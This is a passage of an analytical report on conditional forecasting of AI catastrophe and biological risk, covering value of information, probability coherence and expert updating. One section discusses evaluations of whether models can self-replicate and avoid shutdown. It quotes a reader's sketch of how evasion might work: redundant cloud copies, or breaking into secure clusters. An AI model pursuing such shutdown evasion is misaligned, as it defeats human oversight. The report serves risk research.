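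Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, of which 33 became questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether superforecasters would raise their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI to at least 5%, and the worried group's was whether prominent alignment researchers would halve their estimates. This is reasonable if a trusted colleague's change of mind signals new evidence, but it doesn't identify that evidence.

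Many familiar milestones scored poorly. The median participant in each group would have learned nothing from AI writing published review articles and popular apps, or from US economic growth averaging 4% a year. The median value of each person's best question was 5.3% of the maximum in the worried group and 9.5% among the skeptics. The illustration with the 1% baseline is meant to show how much 9.5% is. However, picking the best of more than thirty answers for each person overstates how informative the questions are. No question for 2030 had a median value above 2.5% of the maximum in either group.

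Some results would have alarmed the skeptics but had little expected value to them as information. If AI caused two separate incidents with large and increasing numbers of deaths by 2030, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the skeptics put the chance of this at only about 1 in 400, and the median value of this information was 0.01% of the maximum.

### Whether evaluators will find a model that can replicate and avoid shutdown

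One test result did interest both camps. The question was whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild". ARC Evals, since renamed METR, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks.

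To find questions whose answers would reduce disagreement between the camps, the researchers used a related measure, the value of discrimination. It compares how much two people disagree now with how much they expect to disagree once they know the answer. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one worried participant. For 49 pairs, one of the two versions of the evaluator question would reduce disagreement the most, and no other question ranked first for more than seven pairs.

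Rosenberg and colleagues work through the middle pair in the ranking. "Blake", a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and "Yael", from the worried group, put it at 22.9%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find all three abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
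| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combine the two people's forecasts of the finding into a single probability of about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives an expected reduction in disagreement of 5.35%, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The report converts this to a gap of 21.5 percentage points, apparently by reducing the original 22.7 by 5.35%. The pair's own forecasts imply a gap of 21.7 points, a reduction of 1 point, or just under 5%.

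The gap between Yael and Blake would narrow only if the evaluators didn't find these abilities. Several more years of progress without them would somewhat reassure Yael, and Blake's estimate would hardly change. If the evaluators did find them, the two would disagree more than before. Other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave only a 1% chance that the evaluators would find these abilities.

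The 5% is low partly because the skeptics start with a low estimate of the risk. If they are consistent, their current estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold in 2030, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore cannot give more than a 10% chance to a discovery that would raise it to 1%.

The worried group also disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others would have been slightly reassured, because it would mean that evaluators were catching such abilities in time.

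The wording adds to the confusion, because the three criteria may differ greatly in difficulty. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong asked what avoiding deactivation required. It could mean renting computers from several cloud companies and keeping spare copies of the model running, so that when somebody turns one off, another takes over. It could also mean breaking into secure private computing clusters and running there. The reader thought that for the largest models, which need specialised hardware, the second task would be much harder than meeting the other two criteria and would take a team of human engineers.

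Since the question requires all three abilities, the hardest one largely determines the answer. A "yes" is fairly likely and only mildly worrying under the easy reading, but unlikely and very worrying under the hard one. A participant in the worried group said their forecast varied massively with what counted as resisting shutdown. One skeptic noted that a model might only barely meet the criteria, and that the question did not require it to be able to harm anyone. Part of the gap between the skeptics' 1% and the worried group's 25% for the finding could therefore come from people interpreting the question differently.

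Two commenters also objected to the study as a whole. One, commenting on another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, argued that the definition of catastrophe leaves out most cases in which AI takes control from humanity, because many people might survive and the economy might even boom. The institute answered that it had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and that the camps were still far apart, at 32% and 1%. The other commenter pointed out that the institute had chosen the skeptics for their skepticism, so their failure to change their minds is weaker evidence about the arguments than it would be if the institute had picked superforecasters at random.

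The evaluator question stays open until the end of 2030, and AI has progressed quickly since the participants answered it. METR (2026) reported in January that AI's "time horizon", which measures the tasks it can do by the human labour they would take, had grown about sixfold in nine months. The ability to do longer tasks probably matters for the first two criteria, since a model that copies itself and covers its own costs has to complete many steps without help. But a time horizon doesn't measure whether a model could keep running when people try to turn it off, and one of the measure's main developers warned that many readers draw conclusions from it that the evidence doesn't fully support. To resolve the question as "yes", an evaluator would have to decide what the third ability means and then find that a model has all three.

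## Whether the probabilities people give are consistent with each other

The biology survey's median estimates of annual epidemic risk were 0.3% overall and 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists. Accepting both estimates limits how likely someone can consider the match. If they thought the chance was 50%, the cases in which the model succeeded would alone contribute 0.5 × 1.5% = 0.75% to the overall risk, more than double the 0.3% estimate.

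### The limit on the condition's probability

By the law of total probability, the baseline is the sum of two parts: P(C) × P(H|C), the risk from cases in which the condition holds, and P(not C) × P(H|not C), the risk from all other cases. The second part cannot be negative, so the first part cannot be larger than the whole. In other words, P(C) × P(H|C) ≤ P(H). Dividing both sides by the conditional forecast gives a limit on how likely the condition can be:

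P(C) ≤ P(H)/P(H|C)

The right-hand side is 1 divided by the risk ratio. For the biology survey's medians it is 0.3%/1.5%, or 20%. Rearranging the same law shows what each value of P(C) implies about the risk if no model passes:

| Chance that the condition holds | Implied risk if it does not hold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.17% |
| 15% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 0% |
| 50% | impossible (below zero) |

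A forecaster at exactly 20% would have to believe that humans could not cause a large epidemic unless a model passed the test. Hardly anyone believes this, because laboratory accidents can happen without AI, so the realistic limit is lower. If a forecaster thinks the annual risk would be at least 0.2% whatever models could do, the limit becomes (0.3 − 0.2)/(1.5 − 0.2), or about 8%.

This is not evidence that the experts contradicted themselves, because many of them presumably thought the condition was unlikely to be met. Most expected models to reach this level years later than the condition assumed.

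### Why group medians can break the rule

The limit applies to one person's probabilities. Researchers usually publish medians, which can break it even when every respondent obeys it. Suppose three people give these answers:

| | Chance of the condition | Risk if it holds | Risk if it does not | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ben | 50% | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Chloe | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.195% |
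| Median | 50% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Each person's baseline follows exactly from their other three answers, but the medians are inconsistent because they come from different people. The median chance of the condition times the median risk if it holds is 1%, five times the median baseline. Ana expects the condition to hold but thinks it is harmless, while Chloe thinks it is dangerous but unlikely. Only Ben thinks it is both likely and dangerous, and his baseline is far above the median.

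Researchers therefore can't judge how well people reasoned by whether the published medians obey the limit. They have to check each person's answers.

Taking the mean of each column still gives inconsistent forecasts. The means for the condition and the two conditional risks imply a baseline of 0.77%, but the mean baseline is 0.63%. A method that works is to calculate each person's probability that the condition and the harm both happen, average those probabilities, and divide by the average probability of the condition. This gives a group conditional forecast of 0.4%/35%, or 1.14%, which is consistent with the mean baseline if the forecast for the other branch is calculated the same way. The method gives more weight to the conditional forecasts of people who think the condition is likely. As with other means, high answers dominate, and Ben's answer accounts for almost four-fifths of the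 mean baseline.

The conditional trees study contains a real example of averages that are inconsistent with each other. To draw a diagram of the experts' views, McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the group's average baseline of 17% by the average risk ratio for each event. According to a footnote, the resulting probabilities do not reproduce the published value-of-information scores, which the researchers calculated for each person before averaging.

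### How people judge conditional probabilities

The textbook definition of P(H|C) is the probability that H and C both happen divided by the probability of C. *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* (Zhao, Shah and Osherson, 2009) tested whether people judge conditional probabilities by making this calculation.

In the first experiment, 45 students looked at sets of 20 coloured shapes. Each set appeared four times for one second each, with the shapes in new positions each time, so that nobody could count them. The students then estimated, for example, the probability that a random shape was red, that it was a red square, or that it was a square assuming it was red. They were shown each set again with different questions, apparently without noticing the repeats.

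Where the true conditional probability was 33%, the students' direct estimates averaged 35%. Dividing their answers to the other two questions gave an average of 70%, mainly because they greatly overestimated the share of shapes with both features, putting it at 19% when it was 10%. The students were good at judging the conditional probability directly, but much worse at judging the numbers normally used to calculate it.

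Another experiment used future events, which are closer to the questions in this field. The researchers recruited 557 people online and wrote 12 pairs of events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 and NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. Each participant answered only one question about each pair. Direct conditional estimates averaged 45%, while the textbook ratio (the probability of both events divided by the probability of the second) averaged 91%. For five of the pairs the ratio exceeded 100%, because participants on average rated both events happening as more likely than the second event happening.

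The participants also rated detailed scenarios as too likely compared with simpler ones. On average, they gave the second event (the merger, in the example) a 46% chance. Other participants gave a 43% chance to that event happening together with the first, and a 42% chance to it happening without the first. Those two should add up to 46%, but they total 85%. Averaging can't explain this, because mean unconditional probabilities add up if each person's do and the groups are similar.

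Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may instead compare two detailed scenarios, one in which both events happen and one in which only the condition does. A ratio calculated this way averaged 50%, close to the direct estimates. An AI forecaster using this method would compare a scenario in which a model passes a capability test and an epidemic follows with one in which the model passes and no epidemic follows.

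These results favour asking for P(H|C) directly rather than calculating it from other answers. They also suggest that a risk ratio may be inflated because the baseline is too low. Someone asked about epidemics in general may not think of an attacker with a chatbot until a later question describes one. Skilled forecasters make related mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters' first answers often implied that extinction together with a warning event was more likely than extinction overall, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. But the participants in the experiments were students and members of the public, and the average probabilities they gave for future events were mostly between 20% and 70%, so they did not have to distinguish small probabilities such as 0.3% and 1.5%.

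People can also confuse P(H|C) with P(C|H), the probability that the condition held given that the harm occurred. The two are connected by Bayes' theorem:

P(C|H) = P(C) × P(H|C)/P(H)

Take a baseline epidemic risk of 0.3%, a risk of 1.5% if a model passes the test, and a 10% chance of a pass. P(C|H), the probability that a model had passed the test if an epidemic happened, is then 50%. Confusing the 1.5% with the 50% is known in court as the "prosecutor's fallacy". *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* calls this fallacy very common, and as frequent among defense lawyers, judges and journalists as among prosecutors.

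Training does not reliably prevent people from confusing the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals* reports a survey of researchers and professionals who work with statistics and epidemiology. Their most common mistake was to treat a statistically significant result, which concerns how probable the data would be if there were no effect, as information about how probable it is that there is no effect. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* describes an experiment by Villejoubert and Mandel that found the same confusion. Participants judged the probability of a hypothesis and of its opposite given some evidence. The two should add up to 100%, but the total was higher or lower depending on the sum of the probabilities of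 the evidence given each hypothesis.

Other studies found less of this confusion. The students in the experiments with coloured shapes gave estimates closer to the correct conditional probability than to the reversed one. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* tested doctors on the output of software that flags possible disease, and found that the confusion did not fully account for their errors. In the biology survey, a forecaster who completely confused the two conditional probabilities would have answered about 50%, so the median of 1.5% suggests that most respondents did not completely confuse them. The survey could not detect a partial confusion that raised a forecast from, say, 1% to 2%.

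### Prompts, adjustment and asking for every quantity

The simplest remedy is to tell people when their answers conflict. In the conditional trees survey, the software multiplied each person's P(C) by their P(H|C) and checked that the result was below their baseline. If it wasn't, the software prompted them once to revise. The researchers contacted anyone whose answers still conflicted at the end. These steps remove contradictions, but the researchers did not test whether the revised forecasts were any better.

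A respondent who answers 50% for the condition, 1.5% for the conditional forecast and 0.3% for the baseline could resolve the contradiction by raising the baseline to 0.75%, cutting the conditional forecast to 0.6%, or cutting the chance of the condition to 20%. The first two changes reduce the risk ratio from 5 to 2, and the third leaves it at 5. If respondents change whichever number is easiest to change, the survey's main result will depend on which number that is.

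The check also catches only impossible answers. A forecaster who gives the condition a 19% chance passes, even though that answer implies a risk of about 1 in 5,400 if the condition is not met. It would be better to prompt every forecaster with their implied P(H|not C) and ask whether they believe it.

Researchers can adjust the numbers themselves instead of asking people to revise them, by moving the numbers to the nearest set that obeys the rules. The result depends on how they measure distance. If they use percentage points, the nearest coherent set to the answers above is 50%, 1.32% and 0.66%. The chance of the condition hardly moves, while the baseline more than doubles, because a large relative change to a small probability counts as a short distance. If they use proportional changes, each number changes by a factor of about 1.36, to 37%, 1.1% and 0.41%. Neither method gives more weight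 to the answer the person had thought about most carefully.

The best recent evidence on adjusting forecasts to make them consistent comes from language models. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had GPT-5.1 search the news and forecast 1,587 questions, along with logically related questions. For example, the probability that a candidate wins by at least 5% cannot exceed the probability that they win by at least 1%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, by only 2.8%. Averaging ten separate forecasts of each question reduced it by 6.6%.

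The researchers then trained a smaller model to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them. It left some inconsistencies but cut the Brier score by 9.3%. When they withheld the reasoning, it cut the score by only 2.7%. The reasoning probably helps because it can reveal which forecast rests on a mistake. A survey could copy this method by asking respondents for a short rationale with each number. But Yuan and colleagues did not include conditional questions, and nobody has shown the same gain for human forecasts of rare harms.

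A survey can also ask for all four quantities, as in the example from Molly's essay, so that one answer can be checked against the other three. This catches inconsistencies that checking the limit on P(C) alone might not.

Asking related questions together makes answers more consistent, at least from language models. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related events in 30 scenarios. In nearly every case, more than half of the sets of answers broke a basic rule of probability when each question had its own conversation. When the questions shared a conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4. But a model with access to its earlier answers can calculate one that fits, and so can a person with a calculator. The fourth answer is most useful as a check if respondents give it before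 they see how it relates to the others and can then revise.

### Consistency tests of language-model forecasters

Some researchers now use language models as simulated experts. Consistency is much easier to study in models than in people, because researchers can ask a model thousands of related questions, which would tire a person.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten checks, three of which involve conditional questions. One tests for the law of total probability. Another requires that P(C) × P(H|C) equal the probability that C and H both happen. The researchers asked each question separately and measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. Answers failed a check if they were at least as inconsistent as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 110%.

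OpenAI's o1-mini, among the best reasoning models at the time, failed the total-probability check 47% of the time on questions from forecasting platforms and 45% on questions written from news articles. It failed the other check 41% of the time on the platform questions and 66% on the news questions.

Inconsistency on the second check was more closely related to forecasting error than violations of the law of total probability were. Across the models tested, its correlation with error was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the law of total probability, the correlations were 0.20 and −0.11. A second way of measuring inconsistency with that law gave 0.77 and 0.06, so the relationship is unstable as well as weak. One reason to expect a weak relationship is that a useless forecaster who answers 50% to everything obeys the law perfectly.

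Newer models give much more consistent probabilities. In *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), seven models read short records, such as a news source's history of true and false reports. In separate conversations, they gave the probability that a new claim was true, the probability that the source was careful, and the probabilities that the claim was true if the source was careful and if it was careless. The last three probabilities imply a value for the first. The direct and implied values differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the largest gaps, equivalent to about 9 points for a probability near 50%.

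Potash also used three wordings for some questions, to separate random variation from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly appeared in some wordings but not others, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini 3.8 Flash's gaps were just as large on average, but more of them persisted across wordings. Surveys of people rarely include the same question in three wordings, so researchers usually can't tell a respondent with contradictory beliefs from one who would have answered differently an hour later.

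The correct probabilities were known in this test, and within every model, larger gaps between the direct and implied answers went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because if two answers to one question differ, at least one must be wrong. Where Gemini's answers conflicted, its direct answer was usually further from the truth, but for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the implied answer was further off on average. Always using the implied answer instead of the direct one would have made Gemini's forecasts more accurate and those of the other two models less accurate.

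None of this shows how models handle risks of one in a thousand. Potash selected questions with answers between 10% and 90%, because extreme probabilities make it too easy to look consistent on the measure used.

### Whether coherence matters if the estimates could be wrong

The classic argument for coherence is that someone who bets on incoherent probabilities can lose money whatever happens. Take the forecaster who gives 50% for the condition, 1.5% for the conditional forecast and 0.3% for the baseline, and who will buy or sell bets at those odds. An opponent makes three trades:

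- Buy a ticket for $3 that pays $1,000 if there is an epidemic.
- Sell the forecaster a ticket for $15 that pays $1,000 if there is an epidemic, with a refund if no model passes the test.
- Buy a ticket for $7.50 that pays $15 if no model passes.

The forecaster loses at least $4.50 whatever happens. If a model passes, the two $1,000 tickets cancel out and the opponent keeps $15 − $3 − $7.50 = $4.50. If no model passes, the opponent refunds the $15 but collects $15 on the third ticket, and so again makes $4.50, plus $1,000 if there is an epidemic.

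Nobody trades with biosecurity experts like this, but a government could run into the same contradiction. It would expect at least 300 deaths a year from epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people if it used the forecaster's baseline, and at least 750 if it used the other two answers. A safeguard could look too expensive on the first figure and worthwhile on the second, so the decision would depend on which answers an official happened to use.

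The argument against giving coherence too much weight is that it is very easy to achieve without knowing anything. Someone who thinks every test result is irrelevant and puts the annual risk at one in a billion is coherent, and so is someone who puts it at 90%. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) states formally that coherence rules out a guaranteed loss but does not establish that a forecast is correct. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the truth as from the answers implied by its other answers.

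Making forecasts coherent can also fail to improve them, or make them worse. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, and the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues asked a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent. If so, a survey that requires coherent answers may collect probabilities that its respondents don't believe.

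Coherence is a minor concern for estimating the level of risk, since forecasters whose baselines differ by a factor of 200 can all be coherent. It matters much more for the risk ratio. A ratio of 5 is a modest effect, and resolving a single contradiction can reduce it to 2. If a forecaster gives a ratio of 5 and also thinks that a pass is more likely than not, at least one of those judgments is wrong, whatever the true risk of an epidemic.

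## Whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would

A forecaster's answers can be consistent with each other on the day of a survey and still poorly predict what that person will believe later. For example, a forecaster might put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a model matches a team of virologists. In effect, they plan to raise their estimate to 1.5% if they learn that a model has done so. Anyone who uses conditional forecasts to decide in advance how to react to a test result is relying on such plans.

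Statisticians call the rule behind the plan Bayesian updating. If a person learns that C is true, and learns nothing else relevant, the new estimate of the harm should equal the old conditional forecast:

New P(H) = old P(H|C)

One argument for the rule is that an opponent who knows how a forecaster will break it can offer bets that together guarantee the forecaster a loss. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a model passes, and would raise the estimate only to 0.5% if one did. The opponent sells the forecaster a $15 ticket that pays $1,000 if there is an epidemic, with a refund if no model passes. The opponent also pays the forecaster $9 for a ticket worth $10 if no model passes. If a model passes, the opponent buys the first ticket back for $5 and gains $15 − $5 − $9 = $1. If no model passes, the opponent refunds the $15, collects the $10 and again gains $1. This works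 only if the opponent knows in advance how the forecaster will change the estimate, so it doesn't show that an unforeseen change of mind is irrational.

People almost always learn more than the condition a survey asked about. In this case, they learned that the model that had matched the virologists by April 2025 was o3, a chatbot they could try for themselves. Under the rule, they should then use their forecast conditional on all of that, which no survey had asked for.

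People may learn only that a condition probably holds. In that case, a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey averages the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the new probabilities that the condition does and does not hold. The forecaster above, who gave the condition a 10% chance, must have put the risk without it at about 0.17%. If they become 70% sure that a model has passed, the new estimate should be 0.7 × 1.5% + 0.3 × 0.17%, or about 1.1%.

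A single change of estimate can't show whether someone follows these rules, because a move from 0.3% to 0.2% could be the right response to many kinds of news. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) shows that the whole set of estimates a person might move to can be represented as responses to learning something if and only if it satisfies a general form of the reflection principle. The simplest form of this principle requires today's estimate to equal the average of the estimates the person expects to hold later. A proper test therefore needs the forecasts people gave beforehand for each possible result, as well as their estimates afterwards.

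### Supposing and learning

In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested whether supposing something affects people's probability estimates in the same way as learning it. In their first experiment, 40 students saw decks of 20 cards, too briefly to count them. Each card showed a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. The students then drew a card face down. Half of them saw one part of the card, such as a green square, and estimated the probability that the other part was, for example, a dog. The rest saw neither part and estimated the same probability supposing that the square was green.

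Both groups had the same information about the deck, so the rule predicts similar answers. But the students who learned the colour or animal missed the true probability by 9 percentage points on average, and those who supposed it missed by 16. With more lopsided decks and 40 new students, the errors were 13 and 21 points.

The third experiment is closer to forecasting. In it, 60 students considered pairs of swing states in the 1992 US presidential election. One group watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost the first state, then estimated the probability of the same result in the second. Another group made the estimate after only supposing the first result, and a control group made it without hearing anything about the first state. The average estimates were 64% for the students who learned the result, 53% for those who supposed it and 51% for the control group,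 so supposing a result had almost no effect. The students who supposed it were about as accurate as someone who answers 50% to every question.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a "deficit of imagination" explains why people don't always change their estimates as they said they would. If lions turned up in your neighbourhood, your other beliefs would change in ways that are hard to foresee now, and people have to foresee such changes to make a conditional forecast.

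The experiments compared different people, so they don't show anyone departing from their own stated plan. In the election experiment, some of the learning group's advantage could come from extra information, which the rule allows them to use. Each student answered five questions, so by the last one the learning group had seen five real results and the supposing group had seen none. The card experiments don't have this problem because each deck was separate.

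In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson distinguish indicative suppositions ("if a model has passed the test") from subjunctive ones ("if a model were to pass"). The conditional probability P(H|C) is usually taken to match the indicative. A forecaster who interprets the condition as subjunctive may imagine today's world with only the test result changed, and ignore what a pass would reveal about the speed of AI progress.

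*Category-Based Updating* (Zhao, 2014) describes a detective who suspects four men and some women, then learns that one of the men, David, has an alibi. Bayesian updating would raise the probability of every remaining suspect in proportion. The detective is still convinced that a man did it, so she divides David's probability among the other three men. An expert who learns that chatbots didn't help novices could similarly shift the risk to trained biologists who use chatbots, leaving the total unchanged.

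If forecasters of AI harm resemble the students in the election experiment, they should change their estimates more after seeing real test results than their conditional forecasts imply. The evidence from biology so far suggests, if anything, that they change them less.

### The trial of novices and what people expected from it

The most direct test in this field comes from two surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute ran before and after respondents learned the results of Active Site's trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the process of making a virus. They had a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no instructions or human help. Four of the 77 people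 with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

With only nine successes, the estimate of the models' effect is imprecise. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

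Other measures favoured the models slightly. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. A larger share of that group also reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of the 22 that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

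Before seeing the results, the 77 forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median prediction of 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models as well. They overestimated the novices' success and greatly overestimated how much the models would help. *Forecasting Social Science*, an analysis of 100 research projects and more than 53,000 forecasts, similarly found that people overestimate the effects of experimental treatments on average, although their average forecast still predicts the actual effect quite well.

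### What changed when the results came in

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimated probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers counts this as a success, arguing that a result that surprises most experts and changes some of their risk estimates is useful for decisions.

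Lower estimates make sense, since the models had done worse than expected. But the forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts by then, and their estimates moved into a much narrower range. Some of the 26 may have lowered their estimates because they saw that the rest of the group's were lower.

If surprise at the trial result caused the changes, the people who predicted it best should have changed their estimates less often than the others. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, six lowered their estimates, eight left them unchanged and one raised them. The share who lowered them, 40%, was the same as in the whole group. Fifteen people are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, and even they may have been somewhat surprised, but this is a reason to doubt that the trial result explains the whole change.

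The fall in the median is also fragile. The main text gives 0.3% as the first-survey median for all 77 people, but a footnote seems to give 0.2% for that group and 0.3% for the 65 who returned. If the footnote is right, losing 12 respondents changed the median as much as the trial did.

Some of the 30 people who didn't change their estimates may have had good reason, either because they had said in advance that the trial had no bearing on the risk of an outbreak or because they had predicted its result correctly. Others may have been stubborn. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (Ahrenshop and colleagues) found that academics and policy practitioners remained optimistic about a trial even after seeing information that should have made them doubt it would find an effect. Those who considered themselves experts on the subject were especially resistant to changing their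 minds.

Checking whether forecasters changed their estimates as they said they would requires each person's earlier conditional forecasts. Active Site wanted the first survey to record how forecasts of biological risk would change with different trial results. Parry and colleagues report medians and how many people raised or lowered their estimates, but they don't report how each person's actual change compared with the change they had stated. Group figures can hide these differences. Suppose one forecaster says a disappointing result would lower their estimate from 0.4% to 0.2% but then doesn't change it, while another says it would make no difference but then drops from 0.4% to 0.2%. Neither did what they said, but their average change matches the average of their stated changes.

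The nearest available comparison uses forecasts for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median risk estimate was 0.3% if the success rate with models was 5%, 0.7% if it was 25%, and 1.3% if it was 50%. The actual success rate in 2025 was close to 5%, and the median estimate after people learned this was 0.2%. That is about as close to 0.3% as one could hope for, given the rounding and the different years. This is mildly reassuring, but it tests only the bottom of the range. The two higher estimates are the ones that would matter for policy, and the 2025 result doesn't show whether people would really raise their estimates that much.

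The forecasters don't expect to find out soon. After seeing the 2025 results, their median forecast for the success rate with models was 7% if the study were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They may be underestimating the models this time. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task began with choosing the right materials, which novices could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, but only 29 of them went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

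Bad advice from the models thus explains some failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A lack of manual skill would still hold novices back even if models improved, but the errors in the advice were already disappearing. A forecaster who lowered the 2028 estimate because novices seemed to lack manual skill therefore has some reason to raise it again, although the trial's result hasn't changed.

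### Why the estimate was still 0.3% after a model passed the virology test

In the 2025 biology survey, the median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists. A model had done so by April 2025. The new panel's baseline in the Active Site survey was again 0.3%, even though the institute began work on that survey in August 2025 or later, when one might expect a baseline of around 1.5%.

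The new panel was made up of different people, who may never have agreed that the virology result would make an epidemic five times as likely. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the panels, although individual estimates of this risk vary enough that two panels could easily differ. Three quarters of the new panel gave 1% or less, so the median would have been well below 1.5% even with a somewhat different selection of similar people. It is possible that the new panel was more sceptical from the start and would have given 0.06% before o3, but nobody asked them for an estimate then.

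The two surveys also defined the outcome differently, but this doesn't help explain the gap between their estimates. The first survey counted epidemics that killed more than 100,000 people. The second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should make its estimates higher. Both sets of forecasts were for 2028 and for outbreaks of human origin.

Ignorance of o3's result is unlikely to be the main explanation for the new panel's risk estimate of 0.3%. Some of the virologists may well not have heard about the result, and those who hadn't would have had no reason to act on it. But the panel gave this low estimate even though it believed mid-2025 models had a large practical benefit. It expected them to raise novices' success rate from 12% to 27%, far more than they did.

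Other news could have offset the virology result, but it would have had to cut the risk by a factor of five to bring 1.5% back down to 0.3%. Even the strong safeguards in the biology survey cut the experts' estimate only by a factor of about three, and nothing on that scale happened in 2025. Some of the news about AI was also concerning. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons in trials the company reported in 2025, and that this contributed to a stricter safety classification for Claude Opus 4. The paper's own study came out too late to affect either Active Site survey, but its results also suggest higher risk. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on biology problems done at a computer, and almost 90% of the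 participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The remaining possibility is that the 1.5% was too high as a prediction of what people would believe. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues seem to be evidence against this, because supposing something changed people's estimates less than learning it did. But the students in the supposing group never gave an estimate without the supposition, whereas the biology experts gave a baseline first and then answered again for thirteen alarming scenarios. Asking for both numbers encourages people to make them different, and someone who leaves the estimate unchanged may worry that they will seem to have missed the point.

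The experts may also have answered sensibly but assumed that the model that matched the virologists would be much more capable than o3. If so, they didn't necessarily update wrongly, because what people learned in 2025 was less alarming than what the experts had assumed.

The most plausible explanation is a combination of the last two and some difference between the panels. The Forecasting Research Institute's planned follow-up with the original experts could test this, especially if the institute also asks them whether they know about o3's result. Until then, it would be a mistake to report the 1.5% as what experts believe now that the condition holds. The 0.3% doesn't show that the virology result was harmless either, since the same panel badly misjudged the trial.

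### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

Researchers can check whether forecasters follow their plans, but this doesn't show whether the plans were good. It matters more whether 1.5% was closer to the truth than 0.3%, which is very hard to find out.

Most conditional forecasts can't be scored, because the condition never occurs. In a survey with thirteen scenarios, only two might come true, and absurd answers about the other eleven wouldn't lower a forecaster's score. Betting markets have the same problem. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a market has to refund every bet if the condition isn't met, which is one reason markets have been slow to offer conditional questions.

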